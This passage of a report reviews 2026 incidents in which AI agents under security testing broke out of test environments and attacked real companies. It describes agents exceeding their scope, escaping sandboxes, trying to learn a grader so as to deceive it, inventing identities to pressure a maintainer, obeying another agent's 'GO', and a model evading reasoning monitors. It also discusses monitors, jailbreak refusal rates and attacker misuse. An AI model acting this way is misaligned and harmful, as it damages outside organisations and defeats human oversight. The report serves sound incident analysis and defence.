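| Model | What it did | How it regarded the target |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Broke into a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | Recognised the company as real but assumed it was in scope |
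| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Nearly always called the internet a simulation |
| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into an unrelated company | Thought the internet was a replica, then realised it was real and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Not yet analysed in depth |

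Irregular's tests of other developers' models went wrong in the same way. OpenAI (2026) reports that one of its models attacked a real website with the same name as a fictional target. Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had hacked another company, and Willison (2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson blaming a misconfiguration by Irregular. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* reports that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, also made changes to the company's internal systems. Google has confirmed that its models also entered real companies' systems during tests. The Indian Express put the number of companies at three in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

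AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs on two cyber ranges in July. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a real attacker would. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. But the runs were not independent, because some agents reused accounts and files that an earlier agent had left behind.

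The largest incident was the intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must write a working attack on assigned software. The test environment was supposed to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other. The agents found previously unknown flaws in it, communicated through an improvised message board, and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

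OpenAI allowed three outside researchers, two from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, to investigate. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), counts roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. The agents recognised that the attack was out of scope. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives looking up solutions as their main motive, but Wijk and colleagues think they mostly wanted to learn how the automatic grader worked so that they could deceive it. The agents gained nothing either way, because OpenAI's grader did not run the check they were trying to evade.

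The investigation lasted six days on OpenAI's premises. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked for an analysis only of events from 7 to 13 July. The investigation's scope excluded the earlier warning signs in training and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own research systems.

### Faulty environments and discounted evidence

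The law firm Lowenstein Sandler warns that these incidents had different causes and that treating them as one would lead to the wrong remedy. At Irregular, the immediate cause was a faulty test environment. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. In July it described the first three as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models.

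Anthropic withdrew that verdict in September. In its July report, it had inferred the models' beliefs only from what they wrote about their situation, which it now thinks was a mistake. It concluded instead that the models had been reckless in pursuing the task and had reasoned in a biased way, favouring interpretations that let them continue.

The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. To register the account it needed, the model looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, which an exercise is unlikely to involve. Early in the run, it noted that publishing the package on the real internet would be wrong, then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated. Anthropic later showed the results of the model's actions, one at a time, to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79 per cent of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled only about 1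 per cent as real. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because Anthropic asked the copies directly, while the 1 per cent counts only remarks the model volunteered. But the model had not just failed to comment, since it described 72 per cent of the results as simulated.

A second experiment suggests that the model's false belief was only part of the problem. Anthropic added signs that the internet was real just as the model was about to commit to its plan. The model then acknowledged that the internet might be real in about 88 per cent of replays, up from about 11 per cent, but it still went ahead in roughly 45 per cent, about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the target was live on the public internet stopped it from using its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22 per cent of replays.

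Opus 4.7 made a different mistake by wrongly assuming it had permission to attack the company, which it knew was real. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. A clear list of permitted targets might have prevented that incident, but would probably have done less to restrain Mythos 5. That model went out of bounds even though AISI's instructions identified the permitted networks and named several forbidden systems. The instructions did not, however, say how the agents could use the internet.

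The research model's decision to stop is also less reassuring than it first appeared. When Anthropic replayed the run, the model continued the attack most of the time. Anthropic had suggested in July that newer models might respond better to signs that a target was real.

### Whether persistence is to blame

Developers want agents that keep working on hard problems, but this persistence may also lead them out of scope. AISI names it as a factor in its incident. Koyalwar's study of practice websites also suggests this, since agents there attacked the test equipment most often when a task had no solution and they could not give up.

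OpenAI has the most detailed figures. Before the incident, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the set but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. In its technical report, OpenAI also says that agents given more room to reason were more likely to join the board.

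This is good evidence that impossible tasks and long runs correlate with scope violations, but it is still an inference that persistence causes them. An agent that works for longer is more likely to come across a message board, even if it is no more willing to break rules. OpenAI says the research model's training may have contributed to the violations. Some agents had earned rewards after probing systems they were not meant to touch, and such probing became more common over one training run. Anthropic looked for a root cause of its models' biased reasoning but did not find one.

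### Checks outside the model

A firewall that blocks every address outside the scope works regardless of what the agent believes or how persistent it is, as does a person who can end the run. In Lin and colleagues' study at a university, a researcher watched each agent throughout. No one watched the agents this way in the tests that went wrong at Anthropic, OpenAI and AISI.

OpenAI already used automatic monitors that read models' written reasoning, but had not applied them to these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Staff would still have had to act on the alert. On 27 June, a security tool had flagged unusual activity, which OpenAI's staff traced to ExploitGym agents using an improvised message board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

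A monitor can also repeat the agent's mistakes. When Anthropic tested new monitors on records of its incidents, those that reviewed the models' reasoning after a run missed the Mythos 5 case because they accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Monitors that could block actions during a run reliably caught the behaviour. Other agents are not a reliable check either. In the Hugging Face attack, one agent hesitated because it had no authority to run code on the company's systems, then took another agent's message-board post of the word "GO" as authorisation.

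*Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (Dev and Nath, 2026) argues that most existing safeguards are better suited to chatbots than to penetration-testing agents. Designers of chatbot safeguards could assume that a person was supervising, the input was trustworthy and the output was only text. A penetration-testing agent reads material that the target controls and runs commands based on what it concludes. Someone who controls the target could plant text there to make the agent attack a system outside the authorised scope.

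### Harm within the scope

An agent can stay within its scope and still do damage. Many systems lock an account after several wrong passwords, so an agent that guesses repeatedly can lock employees out. Heavy traffic can also interrupt a service, as happened on 4 July, before the Hugging Face attack, when the activity of OpenAI's agents took down a shared internal service at the company.

Agents may also leave changes and passwords behind. At AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public view. If a tester's agent left a client's password in public view, an outsider could use it long after the test had ended.

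The review of 111 studies that Markovic describes recommends precautions against most of these harms. It proposes recording where each password came from, which would also help an agent stay within scope, because the agent or its supervisor could check whose system a password opens before trying it. The record should state which method of checking the password the owner has authorised. Something other than the model that took an action should verify the action's effects. After the test, the agent system should restore every file, service, permission, scheduled task and policy that the agent changed. Evaluators should measure how completely it does so and track the risk of lockouts and interruptions.

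Few published scores reflect whether an agent stayed within what it was authorised to test. On most benchmarks, an agent that captures a flag and locks 50 accounts gets the same mark as one that captures it without causing disruption.

The reviewers also cite a study in which web pages planted instructions in an agent's long-term memory, where they persisted into later sessions and on other sites. A testing company that reuses an agent's memory across clients could therefore spread an attack from one client to the next. Clearing that memory between clients would be a sensible part of the clean-up.

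### Testing whether agents stay in scope

To test whether agents stay within scope, OpenAI surrounded the hardest ExploitGym tasks with decoy systems that an agent might attack instead of doing its task. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol targeted the decoys in 56 per cent of tests and GPT-6 Astra in none. Both models ran without the safeguards that protect the public versions. OpenAI's launch announcement also gives zero for Astra but 48 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, a discrepancy that matters little compared with the drop to zero.

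A score of zero on this test does not mean that Astra always stays in scope. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* cites OpenAI's own safety documentation, which describes independent tests in which Astra attacked simulated outside software projects and created fake identities. Socket sells security software, but it did not run these tests. OpenAI designed its test around one known incident, and a model can learn to stay in scope in similar situations without becoming equally careful in others.

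Anthropic tested its models on a replica of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30 per cent. These rates are not comparable with OpenAI's because the tasks differ.

Both tests share a difficulty because a scope test has to be a simulation. Anthropic's newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. They might not have done so on the real internet, in which case the test overstates the danger. A model that recognises a test might also behave better than usual, which OpenAI lists as a limitation of its results.

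### What developers and regulators have done since

OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluation. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also training models to report a broken task or stop safely, which addresses persistence more directly than a firewall does. However, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, which makes monitoring harder, and it could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to try.

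Anthropic has set requirements that outside partners must meet before running unreleased models without cyber safeguards. It has also added a misconfigured task with no permitted solution to its pre-release tests. AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access, is building monitoring that can block actions during a run, and checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route.

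METR, which has agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents, wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst cases throughout the industry. It also wants investigators to be able to run the models and examine their training data. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 cases of agents acting against users' intentions, escaping test environments or faking results. Anthropic's change of verdict between July and September is a good argument for independent investigations, since its first account relied largely on the models' own explanations.

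By mid-October 2026, the European Commission had asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month. Since August, the EU's AI Act has allowed the Commission to evaluate general-purpose models and fine their developers, but some lawyers argue that the Act exempts this kind of testing as research, even though it is the stage at which developers run their newest models with the fewest safeguards.

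## Use by attackers and what restrains it

In the 2026 test accidents, agents attacked outsiders without being told to. Criminals and spies use agents for deliberate attacks, and by December 2026 authorities in Britain and the United States were reporting such attacks on real organisations.

### What investigators have seen

In November 2025 Anthropic reported an early case in which a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for espionage. The group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and succeeded with a few. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. Claude sometimes made the kind of errors that researchers see in tests, such as reporting passwords that did not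 work or presenting public information as secret.

Anthropic's own records of what the model did are strong evidence that the group used AI. Outsiders could check little else in the account because Anthropic did not name the victims or publish technical traces of the attacks.

A year later, the reports concerned many attackers instead of one group. On 24 November 2026 the NCSC announced it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) reports that organisations in several sectors had suffered incidents involving "agentic offensive frameworks", the NCSC's name for scaffolds that let a model carry out an attack. Developers had built these scaffolds for authorised testing. ARTEX, an open-source tool released in July, drew the most attention. Attackers were misusing it within weeks, according to ThreatRoundup's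 *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (2026).

On 5 December, the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) issued a broader warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), about campaigns since at least October against organisations around the world, including governments and police forces. (US agencies are under a presidential order to call AI "super intelligence".) The attackers used agents in several phases, from reconnaissance to data theft. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) adds that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. The victims included federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure.

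These warnings show that attackers are using agents, but not how often. The FBI gave no number of incidents and named no victims or culprits. Some of the signs it lists are circumstantial, such as quick decisions, rapid changes to failed requests and the use of newly found passwords. An agent working by trial and error would behave like this, but a skilled attacker using conventional scripts might leave similar traces. The FBI also lists traces specific to one tool, ARTEX, which are better evidence.

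In other cases, AI use is only suspected. Martin writes that ARTEX was "reportedly" behind an attack on the European Commission in October. Outages also disrupted Microsoft services and several US agencies in the autumn, but Skinner notes that officials blamed most of these on technical faults. The Agriculture Department reported a security incident, but that alone does not show that anyone used AI.

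The size of the rise is uncertain too. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026), Martin reports that by 3 November experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC described a marked rise going back to September. Both can be true, because the attackers in the later reports exploited familiar weaknesses. Victims may also have become better at recognising agents after the FBI published a first alert about ARTEX on 13 November.

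The NCSC considers the attacks faster and cheaper than before, but not novel. They used known weaknesses, and the tools gave attackers no ability that a typical attacker lacked. The agents searched more exhaustively than people, learned from their failures immediately and cost little to run at scale. People still chose the targets and supervised the work, according to ThreatRoundup. The attacks that the NCSC described were much less inventive than the best models had been on Zero Energy, probably in part because old weaknesses were still enough to get in.

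### The argument from cost

An attacker's agent can fail for the same reasons as a tester's, and failures cost money. This suggests an argument that cost restrains misuse:

1. An agent usually needs many attempts to break into a target.
2. The attacker pays for the failed attempts as well as the successful one.
3. Attackers have limited means.
4. They can therefore afford to break into only a few targets, and most targets stay safe.

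If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, an attacker with a budget *B* can expect

number of break-ins = *B* × *p* ÷ *c*

The argument is reassuring only if this number is small, so it needs a low *p*, a high *c* or a low *B*.

The first premise is true of only some targets. On Zero Energy, the best model succeeded in every run, though its safeguards were off and there was no security team to stop it. Attackers also rarely need to take on a well-defended network. The NCSC warns that an agent can take minutes to find a forgotten key or an unprotected interface that might once have gone unnoticed for years. An attacker with no particular victim in mind can look for targets like these.

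Such an attacker may also need only one success among many targets. Suppose an agent makes one attempt on each of 300 organisations, at $10 apiece, with a 1 per cent chance of success each time. The attacker spends $3,000, and the chance of at least one break-in is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

Each organisation had a 99 per cent chance of staying safe, so the argument's conclusion holds for nearly all of them, but the attacker still very probably found a victim. The argument applies better to a spy who is targeting one particular organisation, because that spy cannot make up for a low chance of success by trying others.

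The second premise weakens as prices fall. GPT-6.2 Astra came out less than three months after GPT-6 Astra, and its median cost for solving Zero Energy was 61 per cent lower. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) concludes that price is unlikely to stop a motivated attacker. One simulated network is limited evidence about prices in general, but such a rapid fall makes it risky to rely on cost to restrain attackers for long.

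Attackers may not pay the official price. According to the NCSC, their costs have fallen largely because they can combine ready-made frameworks with cheap open models or access from illegal resellers. When access is stolen, the account's owner or the developer pays for it, so *c* no longer depends on what the developer charges. It does not fall to zero, because the attacker may still have to pay the reseller and can lose the access when somebody notices the theft.

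The third premise is doubtful for states, which can spend far more than a criminal on a target they care about. According to Martin, the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use ARTEX. A criminal's budget is not fixed either, because the proceeds of one attack can pay for the next. In the example above, a break-in costs $1,000 on average, so the attacks are profitable if a break-in earns more than that.

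A defender of the argument can reply that model fees are only part of the cost. A fuller calculation would be that an attempt is worth making when

*p* × *v* > fees + labour + *d* × *L*

Here *v* is the value of a break-in to the attacker, *d* is the chance that the attempt exposes the attacker, and *L* is what the attacker then loses, such as stolen logins, rented machines or freedom. If fees are $2 per attempt and a person's time costs another $5, a 90 per cent fall in fees reduces the total only from $7 to $5.20. The attacker also risks losing *L*, and the NCSC says that today's frameworks are noisy and therefore easy to detect. Hardening a system lowers *p* and may also raise the fees, because the agent has to work for longer.

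This reply saves part of the argument, since labour and detection do add to the cost of an attack, but both costs could fall. Models that work for 40 hours without help need less supervision, and the NCSC warns that future frameworks may focus more on stealth. A noisy attack also hurts the attacker only if somebody notices and responds. Cost therefore probably protects a well-watched, well-maintained network much better than a neglected one, whose owner may have been relying on attackers not having time to find it.

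### Refusal, monitoring and vetted access

Developers can restrain attackers themselves rather than relying on the market. They can train a model to refuse harmful requests, and run separate programs called classifiers that check the model's inputs and outputs for signs of misuse. They can also monitor accounts over time and close those that belong to attackers. OpenAI combines all of these so that one layer can catch what another misses. For accounts it considers high-risk, it refuses a wider range of requests that might have a legitimate purpose.

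GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the requests in OpenAI's own tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to give help it should refuse. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59 per cent, so the share of requests that got through fell by about four-fifths, from 41 to 8.5 per cent. This is a large improvement, but OpenAI chose the requests, and real attackers may make different ones. The tests also appear to cover the model alone, without the classifiers and monitoring around it, so they do not measure how many attackers succeed.

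A model cannot reliably tell from a penetration testing request whether the system's owner has given permission, so it is hard to train a model to refuse only the unauthorised requests. With vetted access, the developer checks who a customer is and then allows that customer more than it allows the public. OpenAI gave Astra's advanced cyber capabilities first to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to other defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

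Until defenders have that access, the safeguards hinder them too. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intends, and warned that they might slow or stop legitimate security work. A small organisation without a security team may find it harder to pass vetting than a large company, although it may need the help more.

### Why a refusal does not show inability

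Safeguards also make test results harder to interpret. When Kassianik and colleagues recorded refusals on Cybench in July 2026, they counted them as failures. Each model made 117 attempts, and an attempt ended at the first refusal they detected. The table separates refusals from other failures, and its solve counts are calculated from the published success rates.

| Model | Refused | Solved | Failed without refusing |
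|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 117 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 106 | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 39 | 77 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 110 | 0 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 0 | 101 | 16 |

Fable 5 scored zero without running any commands, so its score does not measure its ability to solve the tasks. Sol's success rate was 9.4 per cent because it refused in all but 11 attempts, and it succeeded in all 11. Those 11 may have been unusually easy, so they do not show that it would have solved the rest.

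In a later run, after OpenAI had verified the researchers' account at the first level of its vetting scheme, Sol solved 87.2 per cent of the Cybench tasks. Kassianik and colleagues do not attribute this result to verification alone, because the run took place on a different date and OpenAI's systems may have changed. Their caution is justified, since a smaller model in the same family, GPT-5.6 Luna, did worse on Cybench after verification, and Sol's own score on the defensive log-searching task fell from 91.4 to 78.8 per cent. Still, Sol had plainly been able to do far more than its first Cybench score suggested.

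Refusals also make cost per solve a misleading way to compare models. Sol refused nine attempts in ten but had the lowest cost per solve in the first set of runs, at $0.42, because a refusal uses very few tokens.

A score obtained without safeguards, such as AISI's results on Zero Energy, shows what could happen if the safeguards failed or an attacker stole the model. It does not measure what the public can do, so a risk assessment also needs a score obtained with safeguards in place, which shows what an ordinary customer can get.

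### Cheaper tests and slower repairs

The same fall in prices that helps attackers could help organisations that could never afford a penetration test. The yearly test that NIST advised in 2008 may also no longer be enough. The FBI points out that periodic tests measure resilience only against attackers who work at human speed, and recommends that organisations run automated tests on their own networks. Owners also have an advantage over intruders because they can give the agent source code and passwords, let it generate as much detectable traffic as the systems can handle, and run it again after every repair.

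AISI and the NCSC have set out three uses of AI for defenders. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* lists them as hardening systems (which includes testing), detecting and investigating threats, and automating the response to those threats.

Finding more weaknesses makes a company safer only if it also repairs more of them, or at least repairs the right ones. Suppose agents find 40 weaknesses a month in a company's systems and its staff can repair 15, so the backlog grows by 25 a month. If a better agent doubles the number of findings and nothing else changes, the backlog grows by 65 a month.

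Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said in November that the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in the previous month, and that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. Every organisation that uses the software then has to install those patches. In The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*, Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, tells organisations to prepare for a surge of urgent updates. Attackers can also learn from a published patch that older versions have a flaw, so customers who install it late may be worse off for a time.

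The FBI says agents quickly chain minor faults together until they control a network, and it advises fixing the faults on routes to critical systems instead of working down a list ordered by severity. Dos Santos's graph illustrates the same idea, since fixing one well-placed entry blocked many routes. Choosing repairs this way could make a small repair team much more effective, provided the map of the network is accurate.

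Attackers may still benefit more in the short run. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). He does not consider autonomous defence mature enough to rely on. A defender's agent that makes a mistake may shut down its own company, while an attacker's agent working on someone else's network loses only an attempt.

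The FBI nevertheless wants some responses automated, such as cancelling a stolen login or isolating an infected machine, with staff reviewing them afterwards. This does not contradict Chismon, because a fixed rule can carry out those steps and staff can usually reverse them, so they don't require an agent with wide freedom to act.

### The NCSC's advice after Zero Energy

The NCSC published its response to Zero Energy on 1 December, the same day as AISI's results. According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, especially those that fall short of Cyber Essentials, a government-backed standard for basic protection, or the more demanding Cyber Assessment Framework. It expected defenders to be able to detect such attacks, and it did not claim that AI can now reliably break into any hardened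 organisation. It also considered any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier probably out of date.

The advice concentrates on systems that outsiders can reach from the internet. Organisations should disconnect those that do not need to be reachable and put many of the others behind a login or a private network. They should patch what remains within hours and monitor it continuously. If they cannot scan, patch or monitor an old system, they should plan to replace or remove it, and assume in the meantime that an intruder may already be inside. The wider advice is familiar: passkeys or multi-factor authentication, tested backups, rehearsed incident plans, and no unsupported software.

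Patching within hours is hard, because an update can break a working system and many organisations have nobody on duty at night to install it. Reducing exposure first, as the advice recommends, makes this more realistic, since an organisation that takes nine of its ten exposed systems off the internet has only one left to patch that quickly. The advice also fits the attacks seen so far, as the NCSC says good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. It is less certain to stop a model that does original research, but GPT-5.6 Sol failed against Zero Energy, whose defences were much better than those of many real networks.

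### Open-weight models

Refusal, monitoring and vetted access depend on the developer controlling the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, where the developer cannot watch what they do or cut off their access. Kassianik and colleagues recorded no refusals from either DeepSeek model in their main Cybench comparison.

AISI found that recent open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed ones released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. The NCSC expects abilities comparable to those shown on Zero Energy to reach open models during 2027, which is consistent with AISI's finding. If the gap stays the same, an open model would match GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027 and GPT-6.2 Astra between about March and June. Until then, defenders with vetted access could find and repair weaknesses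 with a better model than most attackers can get.

A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, argues that a whole class of models can find vulnerabilities and that this ability will probably spread, so containing a single model would not be enough. It adds that if both sides had comparable tools, the advantage would shift to what people can still contribute and AI cannot, such as niche skills or insiders.

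Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in July 2024 that open models should be safer than closed ones because many people can examine them. In the same month, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration recommended monitoring the risks of open-weight models but not yet restricting the models, because it found too little evidence to justify doing so. Both positions predate the agents that attackers used in 2026, so the evidence on misuse has since changed. But open models also help defenders, because a small company can run one without being vetted and can keep the list of its weaknesses on its own machines.

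Restricting open models would also do little to stop attackers who use stolen or resold access to closed ones. The extra harm from open weights depends on how many attackers could not otherwise get a capable model, and nobody has published a good estimate of that number.

A developer cannot take back a release once people have copied it. ARTEX, which is a scaffold and not a model, disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October. ThreatRoundup cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November, of which 7,596 first appeared after 8 October. Some belonged to researchers and authorised testers, so the count does not measure attacks, but withdrawing the code evidently did not stop people from using it. Model weights are also files that people can copy, so a developer has to judge the risk before publishing them.
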